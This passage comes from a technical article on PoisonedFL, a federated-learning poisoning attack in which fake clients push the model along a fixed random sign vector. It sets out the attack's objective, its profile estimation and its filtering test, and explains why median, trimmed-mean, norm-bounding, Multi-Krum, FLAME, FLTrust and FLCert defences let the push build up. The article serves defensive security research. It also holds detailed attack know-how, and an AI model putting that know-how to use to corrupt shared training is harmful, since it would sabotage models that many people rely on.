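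### Is cancellation the right explanation?

Total displacement is a more direct measure than the flipping rate. Xie and colleagues tracked its length throughout training on the Purchase dataset under six defences. It stayed small under the earlier attacks and became much larger under PoisonedFL.

The CIFAR-10 results for PoisonedFL also include a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of direction. In one variant of the attack, the fake clients kept the fixed direction but sent enormous updates, as in Random. Under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, this variant did about as much damage as the standard attack, which raised the error to 90%. Random's error rates under the same three rules were 37.43%, 34.78% and 34.67%, all within three percentage points of the rates without an attack. Since both attacks sent oversized updates, the difference must come mainly from direction.

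Some of that difference may arise within a single round. The published descriptions don't specify whether Random's fake clients share one draw of noise or each make their own. If they draw separately, the 24 or so in a round would split almost evenly between pushing a given parameter up and pushing it down. One side would typically outnumber the other by only about five, so much of the push would cancel within the round. Testing a version of Random with one shared draw per round would separate this effect from cancellation across rounds.

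If reversed updates lose their force because they become noisy late in training, Fang should compare better with PoisonedFL when training is short. Mouri and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In a CIFAR-10 test with 50 clients, 255 rounds and the trimmed mean, Fang reduced accuracy by 52.4 percentage points and PoisonedFL by 50.85. In Xie and colleagues' 10,000-round CIFAR-10 test, Fang raised the error under the trimmed mean by about 15 points and PoisonedFL by about 55. A steady push has less of an advantage over random signs after 255 rounds ($255b$ against $16b$) than after 10,000, and Fang's direction may still have been fairly steady when the shorter training stopped. The two studies also used different networks and different numbers of clients, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training length.

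Mouri and colleagues also report results that have little to do with cancellation. Against FLAME, PoisonedFL reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 8.85 points, while their own attack, in which each compromised client starts from its genuine update and pushes against it, reduced accuracy by 67.53 points. FLAME probably filtered out most of PoisonedFL's updates, so keeping their direction steady did little to help.

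### What was new about a fixed direction

The idea that small pushes accumulate is older than PoisonedFL. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch and colleagues wrote of "consistently applying small changes to many parameters". In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, first posted in December 2020, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) used that attack as a leading example of a time-coupled attack, one whose perturbations are too small to detect in one round but add up over many. They proved that aggregation rules without memory are vulnerable to such attacks.

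A Little Is Enough submits $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, which shifts every parameter upwards from the genuine average in every round. The submitted value can still change sign when $\mu_j$ does, which the flipping rate would count as a flip, but the added shifts don't cancel each other. Xie and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks in general to inconsistent updates, yet they measured flipping only for MPAF and Fang. A better explanation for A Little Is Enough is probably that its steady shift was too small, so genuine training held it at a harmless level.

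The attack can do damage elsewhere. When Baruch and colleagues corrupted 20% of the workers, a CIFAR-10 model that normally reached 59.6% accuracy lost 45% of that accuracy under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%, because the uncorrupted majority diluted the shift. MNIST was harder to damage, which they attributed to the workers' updates being more similar on an easy task. Greater similarity makes $\sigma_j$ smaller, which leaves less room to hide a shift.

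PoisonedFL's main novelty is that its direction doesn't depend on the genuine clients. Fake clients without data can therefore keep pushing the model in the same direction, which they could not do with A Little Is Enough or Fang. Noise in the genuine updates can't reverse this direction, although it does reverse Fang's. The push also has no endpoint, whereas MPAF's stops once the model reaches its destination.

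In PoisonedFL, the fixed direction also applies to the whole malicious update. A corrupted worker in A Little Is Enough instead submits the genuine average plus a shift, so part of its submission still helps the model learn.

The model must move farther along a random direction for the attack to do the same damage, so it depends on keeping each round's push large as well as steady.

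## How is a large total displacement turned into an objective?

PoisonedFL combines both requirements, a long push and a steady one, in a single optimisation problem. Before the attack starts, the attacker draws a random sign vector $s$ and keeps it until training ends. Xie and colleagues then write the attacker's aim over all $T$ rounds as

$$\max\;\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t \Big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t\Big) = s$$

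The sum is the total displacement. The double bars stand for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constraint requires every parameter with a +1 in $s$ to finish higher than it started and every parameter with a −1 to finish lower. The attacker can influence the result only by choosing what the fake clients send in each round.

A fake client can work on this optimization problem without any training data because the problem involves no data, loss or error rate. The problem's only connection to error is the observation that a large random displacement ruins a model.

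The sign vector does not determine how far each parameter moves relative to the others. With three parameters, the displacements (+5, −1, +1) and (+1, −1, +5) both match the signs (+1, −1, +1) but point in different directions.

Under plain averaging, the problem has no maximum because a single fake client can make the sum arbitrarily large. Aggregation rules that limit or discard what the fake clients send make the problem difficult.

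### From all rounds to one round

The attacker can't directly solve this problem over all rounds. To choose the best updates for round 10, for example, the attacker would have to know what genuine clients will send in later rounds. Those updates depend on future global models, which the attacker's round 10 updates will affect.

Xie and colleagues therefore replace the all-round problem with a smaller one that the attacker faces anew in each round:

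$$\max\;\lVert g^t \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}(g^t) = s$$

If every round meets this constraint, no parameter reverses direction, so each parameter's total displacement is the sum of the distances it moves in each round. A toy model with three parameters and three rounds shows how this differs from using a sign vector that changes between rounds. Only the signs differ between the two versions; the parameters move by the same amounts (in thousandths, say).

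| Round | Amounts | Fixed signs | Changing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | (+3, −1, +2) | (+3, −1, +2) |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | (+2, −2, +1) | (−2, +2, +1) |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3 | (+1, −3, +3) | (−1, −3, −3) |
| Total | | (+6, −6, +6) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Length of total | | 10.4 | 2 |

The changing signs in this example cancel unusually well. Averaged over all possible choices of signs, the squared length of the total is 42, which corresponds to a length of about 6.5. So after three rounds, a fixed sign vector typically makes the total less than twice as long as changing signs do, but this advantage grows with the number of rounds.

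However, equal signs alone do not guarantee a large total displacement. If $T$ updates each have length $r$ and all have the same signs, the length of their sum is between $r\sqrt{T}$ and $rT$. It reaches $rT$ only if the relative sizes of the entries are the same in every round. It drops to $r\sqrt{T}$, no better than with random signs, if each round moves a different set of parameters. In practice the sum should be near the upper end. Even if the sizes in each round were the absolute values of fresh draws from a normal distribution, the total length would be about $0.8\,rT$ over a long training run.

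The per-round problem is also stricter than the original. If a parameter moves by +5, −1 and +5 over three rounds, its total change of +9 satisfies the all-round constraint, but the second step violates the per-round constraint. An attacker who planned ahead might accept such a step.

Solving each round separately ignores how the current push affects later rounds. A very large update now might lead the server to permanently remove the fake clients, and genuine clients may correct a displaced model more strongly. Xie and colleagues do not prove that the best push in each round comes close to the best total displacement. Solving each round separately is a heuristic, but a reasonable one because the alternative is to predict thousands of future updates.

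### The form of the malicious update

Even the per-round problem is out of the attacker's reach, since its solution depends on the aggregation rule and on the genuine updates of the current round, and the attacker sees neither. Xie and colleagues therefore impose the signs on the only thing the attacker does control. Every fake client that takes part in round $t$ sends

$$k^t \odot s$$

where $k^t$ is a vector of magnitudes, none of them negative, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. The malicious update always has the signs $s$. The aggregated update may not.

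For some parameters, a minority of clients can't give the aggregate the sign that $s$ specifies. In the earlier example of five clients, the four genuine values ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, and no number from the fifth client could have made the median negative. If $s$ has a −1 for such a parameter, the per-round problem has no solution under the median, and the attacker can only slow the parameter's rise. A minority has a better chance where some genuine values are positive and others negative, because a small shift can then change the result's sign.

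The magnitudes have two parts:

$$k^t = \lambda^t\, v^t$$

The unit vector $v^t$ gives how much each parameter moves relative to the others, and the number $\lambda^t$ sets the overall scale. For the amounts 3, 1 and 2 from the toy case, $\lambda^t$ is 3.74 and $v^t$ is (0.80, 0.27, 0.53).

Genuine updates change some parameters much more than others, so a malicious update that changed them all equally would look different, and some rules would discard it. A larger scale moves the model farther if the update is accepted but also makes it more likely to be rejected.

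Imitating the genuine profile may also make a push of a given length more harmful. The earlier estimate for small pushes, half the sum of $e_j^2 H_{jj}$, gives more weight to parameters with high curvature. Take two parameters with curvatures 9 and 1 and a push of length 1. Moving both equally raises the loss by 2.5 on average, while moving them in the ratio 3 to 1 raises it by 4.1. The loss is often sensitive to the parameters that genuine updates move a lot, so a copied profile probably shifts more of the push onto high-curvature parameters. The push then uses some information about the task through its sizes, even though its signs are still random.

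### What successive global models reveal

The difference between two successive global models is the last aggregated update, which combines contributions from the genuine and fake clients. The attacker knows what the fake clients sent and can try to remove it. In PoisonedFL, the attacker scales the fake clients' last update to the length of the whole aggregated update, then subtracts it from the aggregated update. The absolute values of the remaining entries serve as the estimate of the genuine profile.

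This estimate is rough because the subtraction is exact only if the malicious part of the aggregated update was as long as the whole, which is nearly true when the attacker's push dominates the round. If the server discarded every malicious update, the aggregated update was entirely genuine, and the subtraction contaminates it with an equally long piece of the attacker's push. The resulting profile is then a blend of the genuine one and the attacker's previous guess. Xie and colleagues report no direct comparison between estimated and true profiles, so this step is supported only indirectly, by the damage the whole attack does.

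The attacker also scales its push in proportion to the length of the last aggregated update, assuming that the server will not treat updates of similar size as unusual. This can create a feedback loop, because a push that gets through lengthens the aggregated update, which makes the next push larger.

### Testing whether the push gets through

The attacker is not told which updates the server accepted, but the global models provide indirect evidence. When the server accepts malicious updates, the signs of the model's parameter changes tend to match the signs of those updates. PoisonedFL uses a statistical test to check for this match.

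The attacker takes the change in the global model over a recent run of rounds and counts how many parameters moved in the direction given by $s$. The null hypothesis is that the defence removed the push, so that the movement has nothing to do with $s$. Each parameter then matches with probability one half, as in a coin toss. For $d$ parameters, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with

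$$\text{mean } \frac{d}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}$$

With one million parameters, chance gives 500,000 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A count more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean occurs by chance only 1% of the time, so the attacker can reject the null hypothesis at about 501,163 matches, or 50.12% of the parameters. With 10,000 parameters, the threshold is about 51.2%.

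If the count passes, the attacker keeps the push at the same strength relative to the model's own steps. If it fails, the attacker assumes that the server has been filtering the malicious updates and reduces that strength.

A binomial test is valid here even though neighbouring parameters in a network often move together and such dependence usually invalidates the test. The attacker drew each entry of $s$ independently, so if the model's movement is unrelated to $s$, the matches behave like independent coin tosses however strongly the movements depend on each other.

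The assumption that the movement is unrelated to $s$ is less secure. If some pushes got through before the server began to filter, the model is displaced along $s$ and genuine training pulls it back. Its movement then tends to oppose $s$, so fewer than half of the signs match and a false report of success is less likely. The opposite mistake is also possible. Once genuine training balances a steady push, the model barely moves along $s$, and the count returns to about half even though every push is getting through. The attacker would then conclude that the defence was working and weaken an attack that was keeping the model displaced.

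The test is also far more sensitive than the attacker needs. Suppose genuine training shifts each parameter by a normally distributed amount over the period tested. A push of only 0.3% of that shift's standard deviation is enough, on average, to bring the matches to 50.12%. Passing the test therefore shows that the attack has some effect on the parameters, but shows little about whether it will ever do damage.

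### Does a long displacement mean a high error?

The table uses measurements by Xie and colleagues on the Purchase dataset to show how far the attack achieved its objective and whether doing so raised the error. It lists the share of parameters whose total displacement matched $s$, the length of that displacement, and the error rates.

| Rule | Signs matching $s$ | Length | Error without attack | Error with PoisonedFL |
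|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 94.93% | 66 | 12.25% | 28.09% |
| Multi-Krum | 100.00% | 254 | 11.09% | 73.59% |
| Norm bounding | 100.00% | 339 | 8.26% | 70.72% |
| FLTrust | 100.00% | 391 | 21.45% | 67.27% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.95% | 657 | 8.35% | 53.86% |
| Median | 99.88% | 709 | 16.73% | 70.50% |

The attack nearly met the sign constraint under all six rules, although it imposed the signs only on its own updates. Under FLAME, about one parameter in twenty ended up displaced in the wrong direction. These errors hardly matter in themselves, since one random pattern of signs should do about as much harm as another.

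The length of the displacement is a less reliable guide to damage. FLAME had the shortest displacement and the lowest error, as the reasoning behind the attack would suggest. But error was 20 points lower under the trimmed mean than under Multi-Krum, even though the displacement was more than two and a half times as long. None of the six models reached the 99% error of random guessing, even at a displacement length of 709.

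Under the trimmed mean, the Fang attack moved the Purchase model by a total of only 61 and raised its error to 70.02%. PoisonedFL moved the model more than ten times as far but did less damage, presumably because Fang's direction was much closer to the worst case.

The timing of the push may explain part of the mismatch. The landscape experiments in an earlier section displaced networks that had finished training. PoisonedFL pushes while training continues, and genuine clients start each round from the displaced model. They can't easily undo the push, but they can adjust the model in other directions to offset some of the harm. How much they offset could differ between aggregation rules, so displacements of equal length may produce different errors. The profile of the push also varies with the rule, because the attacker derives it from the aggregated updates.

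No theorem closes this gap. A proof would have to show that, for the kind of model that training under attack produces, the loss is high at a given distance along nearly all random directions. The second-order estimate doesn't help at such distances. The objective also allows the rare long displacements that do no harm, although a random $s$ is very unlikely to lead to one.

Xie and colleagues point out that many robust aggregation rules guarantee that a limited number of malicious clients can't change the learned parameters much, but that a limited change in the parameters doesn't guarantee a limited change in the error rate. Their own objective also measures success by the change in parameters, so experiments are needed to connect that change with error.

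### Other ways to state the attacker's aim

Fang and colleagues maximise the deviation against the genuine direction in a single round. They first tried an objective that rewarded deviation in any direction. It worked well against Krum but much less well than the fixed-direction objective against the trimmed mean and the median, so consistent signs were useful even within one round.

In Fang's attack on Krum, the malicious model is the received global model minus a multiple of the genuine sign vector. Like PoisonedFL's update, the resulting update multiplies signs by magnitudes, but here all the magnitudes are equal. The crucial difference is that Fang's signs come from genuine training and can change every round.

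Fang and colleagues show that an attacker with full knowledge can solve the one-round objective exactly for the trimmed mean, by submitting values beyond the most extreme genuine ones on the appropriate side. PoisonedFL has no comparable result for any aggregation rule, but the exact solution applies only to one round.

Cao and Gong, by contrast, set the objective of MPAF over the whole of training:

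$$\min\;\lVert w^T - w_{\text{bad}} \rVert$$

If the distance reaches zero, the final model is the bad model, which the attacker chose for its low accuracy. Reaching the target therefore guarantees high error, which a long displacement along $s$ does not. Partial progress does not guarantee high error either, because a model halfway between a good model and a bad one might still work. An aggregation rule that limits each round's push may stop the attack well short of its target.

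The choice of target can also work against an attacker who wants a large displacement. Under norm bounding, Xie and colleagues measured a total displacement of only 3 for MPAF on Purchase, against 23 for the Random attack and 339 for PoisonedFL. MPAF evidently held the model close to where it started, which suggests that the bad model it targeted in these tests was at or near the initial one. The error still rose to 26.02%. An attack can do harm by preventing the model from learning, but such an attack would fail under an objective that rewards distance from the start.

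| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Rounds covered | What full success would guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | deviation against the genuine direction | one | the largest such deviation in that round |
| MPAF | closeness of the final model to a bad one | all | the bad model's error rate |
| PoisonedFL | length of the total displacement with signs $s$ | all, approximated one at a time | a long displacement, with high error likely but unproven |

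Research on data poisoning has gone further and asked whether an attacker can reach a given set of parameters at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, study attackers who want one particular input misclassified and can only add or replace training examples. They use a result from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), which shows that training on the clean and poisoned data can converge to a chosen set of parameters only if the poisoned share of the data exceeds a lower bound. The bound depends on how the clean data's gradient at those parameters lines up with the parameters. Below it, no choice of poisoned examples can cancel that gradient.

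A fake client in federated learning has more freedom, because it can send any vector, not only one that real examples can produce. But the model still stays displaced only if the push that survives aggregation offsets the pull of the genuine clients. Xie and colleagues do not derive a minimum number of fake clients or a minimum push from this requirement, so whether PoisonedFL can ruin a particular model depends on how much of each round's push the aggregation rule lets through.

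## Why do defences that judge each round separately let the push build up?

An aggregation rule can limit how far fake clients move the model in one round, but the model keeps that movement and the next round adds to it. If a rule lets through a bias of at most $b$ per round, the total after $T$ rounds can still reach $Tb$. The total gets closer to $Tb$ when the bias keeps a steadier direction and the genuine clients' updates pull the model back less strongly.

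### What a single round lets through

Suppose all 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients take part in a round, and the genuine values for one parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The fake clients all send higher values. The median of the 1,440 values is then the 720th from the bottom. Only genuine values lie that low, so the median is at the genuine clients' 60th percentile, 0.25$\sigma$ above their own median.

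The fake values can lie anywhere above that percentile without changing the result, so enormous updates did about as much damage under the median as moderate ones.

The trimmed mean allows an even larger shift. If the server removes 240 values at each end, it discards all the fake values at the top and the lowest fifth of the genuine values at the bottom. The remaining 960 values are all genuine, but their average is 0.35$\sigma$ too high.

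These shifts depend on the share of clients that are fake, not on the number of fakes. When the server picks a tenth of all clients, 24 fakes among 144 participants have the same effect on average as 240 among 1,440. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that the attack's effect on FashionMNIST barely changed when they varied the share of clients taking part from 1% to 100%.

One biased round would be hard to notice. With 120 genuine clients, the median varies by about 0.12$\sigma$ from round to round by chance, so a shift of 0.25$\sigma$ is only about twice the usual noise. Over 100 rounds, however, the shift adds up to 25$\sigma$, while the noise adds up to only about 1.2$\sigma$.

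The bias matters most near convergence, when the genuine average approaches zero and a shift of 0.25$\sigma$ can decide which way the parameter moves.

Small shifts in every parameter add up to a large one overall. If each of a million parameters shifts by 0.25$\sigma$, the aggregated update is off by 250$\sigma$. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, class the median and the trimmed mean as weak aggregators because their worst-case bias grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Their own rule, a strong aggregator, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie far out along it. The bias of a strong aggregator is at most a constant times the square root of the largest variance of the genuine updates in any direction.

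That variance can be large when there are few clients and many parameters. With 120 genuine clients and independent noise in a million parameters, its square root is about 92$\sigma$. Even with a constant of 1, the guarantee would be less than three times as tight as the median's 250$\sigma$. This is only a rough guide, because noise in real updates is not independent across parameters. The proof also assumes that fewer than one vector in twelve is corrupt, although Lee and colleagues found that their rule still worked in tests with 20% corrupt. They warn that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step by much.

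### Norm bounding

Under norm bounding, the server shortens every update to at most $M$ and averages the results. If 24 of 144 updates have length $M$ and point the same way, they add

$$\frac{24}{144}\,M=\frac{M}{6}$$

to the aggregated update in that direction. Karimireddy and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that clipping works well in a single round, since a malicious share $\delta$ can move the average by at most $\delta$ times the clipping length. Over $T$ rounds, a steady push can still add up to $TM/6$.

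The genuine clients outnumber the fakes by five to one, but their updates are less aligned with each other. If the genuine updates all pointed the same way, they would contribute $5M/6$. Late in training, their directions may be nearly unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, the 120 updates of length $M$ would contribute only about $0.076M$, less than half as much as the fake clients.

For example, with $M$ = 1 and the 1,663,370 parameters of McMahan and colleagues' digit recogniser, a push spread evenly over all parameters would move each by 0.00013 per round. Over 6,000 rounds, each parameter would move by 0.78, well above the 0.1 that ruined most of the networks Sun and colleagues tested. This calculation leaves out any correction by the genuine clients.

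The bound may also loosen during an attack if it follows the average length of the genuine updates, as in the tests of Xie and colleagues. Once the push starts to raise the loss, those updates probably become longer as the genuine clients try to correct the model, which raises $M$ and allows a larger push.

### The pull of the genuine clients

In the earlier simple model of this correction, each round removed a fixed fraction $k$ of the displacement, which levelled off at $b/k$. Near a minimum of the loss, that fraction depends on the curvature. If the curvature is $h$ and the parameter is displaced by $x$, the gradient is $hx$. Genuine training with learning rate $r$, the factor that sets the size of its steps, moves the parameter back by $rhx$. The fraction is therefore $rh$, and the displacement levels off at

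$$x=\frac{b}{rh}$$

The table shows this for $r$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.001, along with the displacement after 6,000 rounds and the resulting rise in the loss, $\tfrac12 hx^2$.

| Curvature $h$ | Final displacement | After 6,000 rounds | Rise in loss after 6,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 5.8 | 0.002 |

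The same push moves the model much farther in flat directions, where the genuine clients' updates barely counteract it. These directions also account for most of the rise in loss, though the flattest ones contribute less because the displacement there is still growing when training ends and the loss is not very sensitive to it.

These numbers are only an illustration, calculated for each direction separately with constant curvature. In a real network, the curvature changes as the model moves, and clients usually take several training steps before they reply. But trained networks do have many nearly flat directions, so a random push can accumulate substantially along them.

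A lower learning rate would not necessarily help. Genuine updates shrink in proportion to $r$, and so does the bias that the median allows, because it is a fixed fraction of their spread. If $\sigma_g$ is the spread of the genuine gradients, the bias is $0.25\,r\sigma_g$ and the final displacement is

$$\frac{0.25\,r\sigma_g}{rh}=\frac{0.25\,\sigma_g}{h}$$

The learning rate cancels out. Smaller steps average out ordinary training noise better, but here they only delay the attack.

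The best-known guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on this pull. Yin and colleagues obtained their strongest results for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With $m$ machines, $n$ examples on each and a malicious share $\alpha$, they showed that no method can bring the error in the parameters below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

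and that the trimmed mean reaches this limit. More machines reduce only the second term. In the MNIST experiments of Xie and colleagues, each genuine client has 50 examples. With one sixth of the clients fake, the malicious term is about 0.024 and the other about 0.004, apart from constant factors. The attackers' influence stays bounded in this theory because every direction has some minimum pull. Neural networks offer no such assurance.

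*FLTrust* (2020), which compares clients with the server's own clean data, also assumes strong convexity to prove its guarantee. The guarantee bounds the final model's distance from the best model for any number of malicious clients, but it requires every client's data and the server's data to come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of data on people's phones.

For non-convex losses, the guarantees limit the size of the gradient. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the server's gradient estimate may be wrong by up to $\Delta$ in each round, no algorithm is guaranteed to reach a point where the true gradient is smaller than $\Delta/2$. The paper's own algorithm gets within a constant factor of this limit.

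A model can, however, have a small gradient and still be far from a good one. In the simple model above, the displaced parameter comes to rest where the gradient is $b/r$, or 0.01, whatever the curvature. Its distance from the minimum does depend on the curvature, and can be 0.01 or 100. Attackers can also exploit saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Without an attack, training would normally move off a saddle point, but attackers can cancel the slight slope near it and so create a false minimum far from any real one.

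### A limit for all rules without memory

As Bareilles and colleagues showed, no rule can remove all bias from a single round, but one might still hope that the final model ends up close to the best one. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee this if it ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. Their Theorem II rests on these assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate.
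- Each genuine worker sends a noisy gradient that is correct on average and has variance at most $\sigma^2$. The noise is independent between workers.
- At most a share $\delta$ of the workers are malicious. They know everything the others compute, and they are the same workers in every round.
- The algorithm is permutation-invariant. If someone shuffled the senders' names separately in each round, its output would stay the same.

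A memoryless rule keeps no record of individual clients across rounds, and an average of the server's past aggregated updates doesn't provide one.

For any such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem with minimum curvature $\mu$ on which the expected loss stays above its lowest possible value by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Running more rounds doesn't remove this error. The theorem requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ malicious workers for a run of $t$ rounds, or 39 workers when $t$ is 6,000.

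The proof uses two problems, each with a single parameter $x$, that look the same to the server but have different answers. The versions below have 1,440 workers, of whom up to 240 may be malicious, and $\sigma$ = 1.

In the honest problem, no workers are malicious. Each worker usually sends the gradient $\mu x$ but has a 1 in 36 chance of sending $\mu x-6$ instead. About 40 workers do so in each round. These unusual values are genuine information, because they bring the average gradient to $\mu x-1/6$, which puts the minimum at $x=1/(6\mu)$.

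In the attacked problem, every genuine worker always sends $\mu x$, and the minimum is at $x=0$. In each round, about 40 malicious workers send $\mu x-6$, and the other malicious workers behave normally.

The server receives about 1,400 ordinary values and 40 unusual ones in both cases. Without the senders' history it can't tell which problem it faces, so it must give the same answer to both. If it chooses the $x$ halfway between the two minima, the loss in each problem is too high by $0.0035/\mu$, which is negligible for $\mu$ = 1 but 0.35 for $\mu$ = 0.01.

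(One inequality in the published proof points the wrong way, but the argument works once it is reversed.)

The example also shows that a rule can fail without letting an attacker through. The median ignores the 40 unusual values, which gives the right answer when they come from an attacker but the wrong one when they are honest. Plain averaging includes them, so it is right only in the honest case.

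Karimireddy and colleagues showed this kind of failure on real data. They made each class of MNIST digits half as common as the one before and trained with 16 honest workers, each using one image at a time. Models trained with the median, the geometric median (a version for whole vectors) or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because these rules treated the information about rare digits as outliers.

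Tracking which worker sends each value across rounds would resolve the ambiguity. In the honest problem, every worker occasionally sends the unusual value, while in the attacked one it always comes from the same group of 240 workers. This works only if the attackers are the same workers throughout. If different workers could be malicious in each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory.

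Similar data across clients would not prevent the failure either. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) restates the result and notes that the failure occurs even when all genuine workers minimise the same function. The noise from training on small batches is enough to hide the attack.

The theorem is limited evidence about deep networks. It proves that each algorithm does badly on some problem, not that digit recognition is such a problem. The problem in the proof has one parameter and constant curvature, and the bound is on the loss, not the error rate. Karimireddy and colleagues say that attacks on memoryless rules eventually lead to divergence, but for a fixed $\mu$ the theorem shows only that the error never disappears, not that it keeps growing. The bound's dependence on $\mu$ agrees with the pull-back calculation above, in which flatter directions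 allow more damage, but neither predicts the damage to a particular network.

The attacker in the theorem also knows much more than PoisonedFL's fake clients do. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for memoryless rules, but only measurements can show whether a given rule would stop this weaker attacker.

### How malicious updates get past the filters

Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust are designed to exclude suspicious updates or reduce their weight, so they should stop a steady push if they detect it in every round. On the Purchase dataset, however, Xie and colleagues found that an average of 32.38% of PoisonedFL's malicious updates passed Multi-Krum and 44.25% passed FLAME.

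The standard deviation across rounds was about 2 percentage points for Multi-Krum and 8 for FLAME. If the filters had accepted all the malicious updates in some rounds and none in others, the standard deviation would have been close to 50. Both filters therefore seem to have let some malicious updates through in nearly every round.

Multi-Krum looks for updates that lie far from the others, but in a space with many dimensions even genuine updates lie far apart. Suppose each genuine update differs from the genuine average by a deviation of length $\rho$, and these deviations are nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two genuine updates is then about $2\rho^2$. A malicious update at distance $a$ from the genuine average, in an unrelated direction, has a squared distance of about

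$$\rho^2+a^2$$

from each genuine one. As long as $a$ is less than $\rho$, it is closer to the genuine updates than they are to each other. Identical fake updates also count as each other's nearest neighbours, which improves their scores further.

A drift can build up steadily even if only a third of the malicious updates get past the defence. In the tests, Multi-Krum kept as many updates as there were genuine clients. With 120 genuine and 24 fake clients, if 32% of the fake updates passed, they would make up about eight of the 120 kept, or 6.5%. If each lay a distance $\rho$ from the genuine average, they would shift the result by 0.065$\rho$. The random deviations of the other 112 would contribute about 0.088$\rho$, so the push would be smaller than the noise in any one round. After 100 rounds, the push would add up to 6.5$\rho$ and the noise to only 0.9$\rho$.

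FLAME compares the angles between clients' whole local models, each of which is the global model plus that client's update. The shared global model is usually much longer than any update, so even quite different updates give models that point in almost the same direction. If the global model has length 100 and an update has length 1, the update can turn it by at most about 0.6 degrees. A push that lengthens the global model would make the angles even smaller. This may be why FLAME accepted so many malicious updates, although Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation. The random noise that FLAME adds at the end doesn't stop the push either, because the noise is new each round and largely averages out.

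The pass rate alone doesn't determine how far the model moves, because it counts updates without regard to their length. FLAME accepted a larger share of malicious updates than Multi-Krum, yet total displacement on Purchase was 66 under FLAME and 254 under Multi-Krum. FLAME also clips the updates it accepts, and PoisonedFL may have sent weaker updates after its own test showed signs that the server was filtering them.

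FLTrust was no better at telling malicious clients from benign ones. It gave malicious updates an average normalised trust score of 0.008 and benign updates 0.007. If the scores in a round add up to 1, as the weights in FLTrust's formula do, the 24 fake clients among the 144 would together have about 19% of the weight, slightly more than their 17% share of the clients.

FLTrust sets negative scores to zero, so a random direction can get positive weight on average even though it should agree with the server's update no more often than it disagrees. If the agreement fluctuates around zero, the malicious updates get no weight in some rounds and positive weight in others. The measured scores fit this pattern. The standard deviation was 0.010 for malicious updates, which is larger than their average score, and 0.002 for benign ones. The genuine clients' raw agreement with the server may also be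 weak, since the server's update on Purchase comes from only 200 examples, but the normalised scores don't show how weak.

FLTrust limits the length of the push by rescaling every client's update to the length of the server's. But this also enlarges short updates, so FLTrust scales a fake client's weak push up to full length whenever the client's trust score is positive.

*FLTrust* included tests against attackers who knew the rule and optimised their updates against it, but these attackers used the one-round objective of Fang and colleagues. A rule can pass such a test and still let through a smaller, steadier bias.

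### Why a vote between models doesn't help

FLCert relies instead on a vote between models, each trained by a separate group of clients. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that a limited number of malicious clients cannot change the outcome of the vote, whatever they send and however many rounds they have. The proof assumes that a single malicious client can completely control its group's model, so the guarantee holds however the push builds up inside a group.

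At worst, each malicious client takes one vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If $n_y$ models vote for the winner and $n_z$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against about

$$\frac{n_y-n_z}{2}$$

malicious clients, rounded down. Ties go to the class with the lower number, which can reduce the result by one.

Xie and colleagues used ten groups, so even a unanimous vote was safe against at most five malicious clients, and their experiment had 240. Random assignment put about 24 of these fake clients in each group alongside 120 genuine ones, so every group had about the same share of fakes as the whole system.

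When there are more malicious clients than its guarantee covers, FLCert is only as robust as the rule used to train the group models. That rule was the median here, so each of the ten models was exposed to the same shift of about 0.25$\sigma$ per round. Voting can correct mistakes made by a few models, but not damage that affects most of them.

More groups would strengthen the guarantee. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, Cao and colleagues could certify 81% accuracy on MNIST against 100 malicious clients. The server would need at least 480 groups to certify even a unanimous prediction against 240 fake clients. With 1,440 clients in total, each group would average three, and each model would learn from about 125 genuine images in the MNIST set-up of Xie and colleagues.

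## How much damage has been measured, and how far does it generalise?

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defences, for a total of 45 cases. The defences are the seven rules described so far and FLDetector, which looks for clients that behave suspiciously over many rounds.

They used the set-up described earlier, with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, a tenth of whom took part in each round. A genuine client made one pass over its own data per round. Training lasted 6,000 rounds on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. (The published settings list FEMNIST under both lengths and Purchase under neither, so one entry is probably a slip.)

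The clients had little data. Dividing the training sets among 1,200 clients gives an average of 50 images each on MNIST, about 42 on CIFAR-10 and 150 shopping records on Purchase. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, half the images of each class went to a single group containing a tenth of the clients. On CIFAR-10, the group received a fifth of the images, which is closer to the tenth it would get in an even split.

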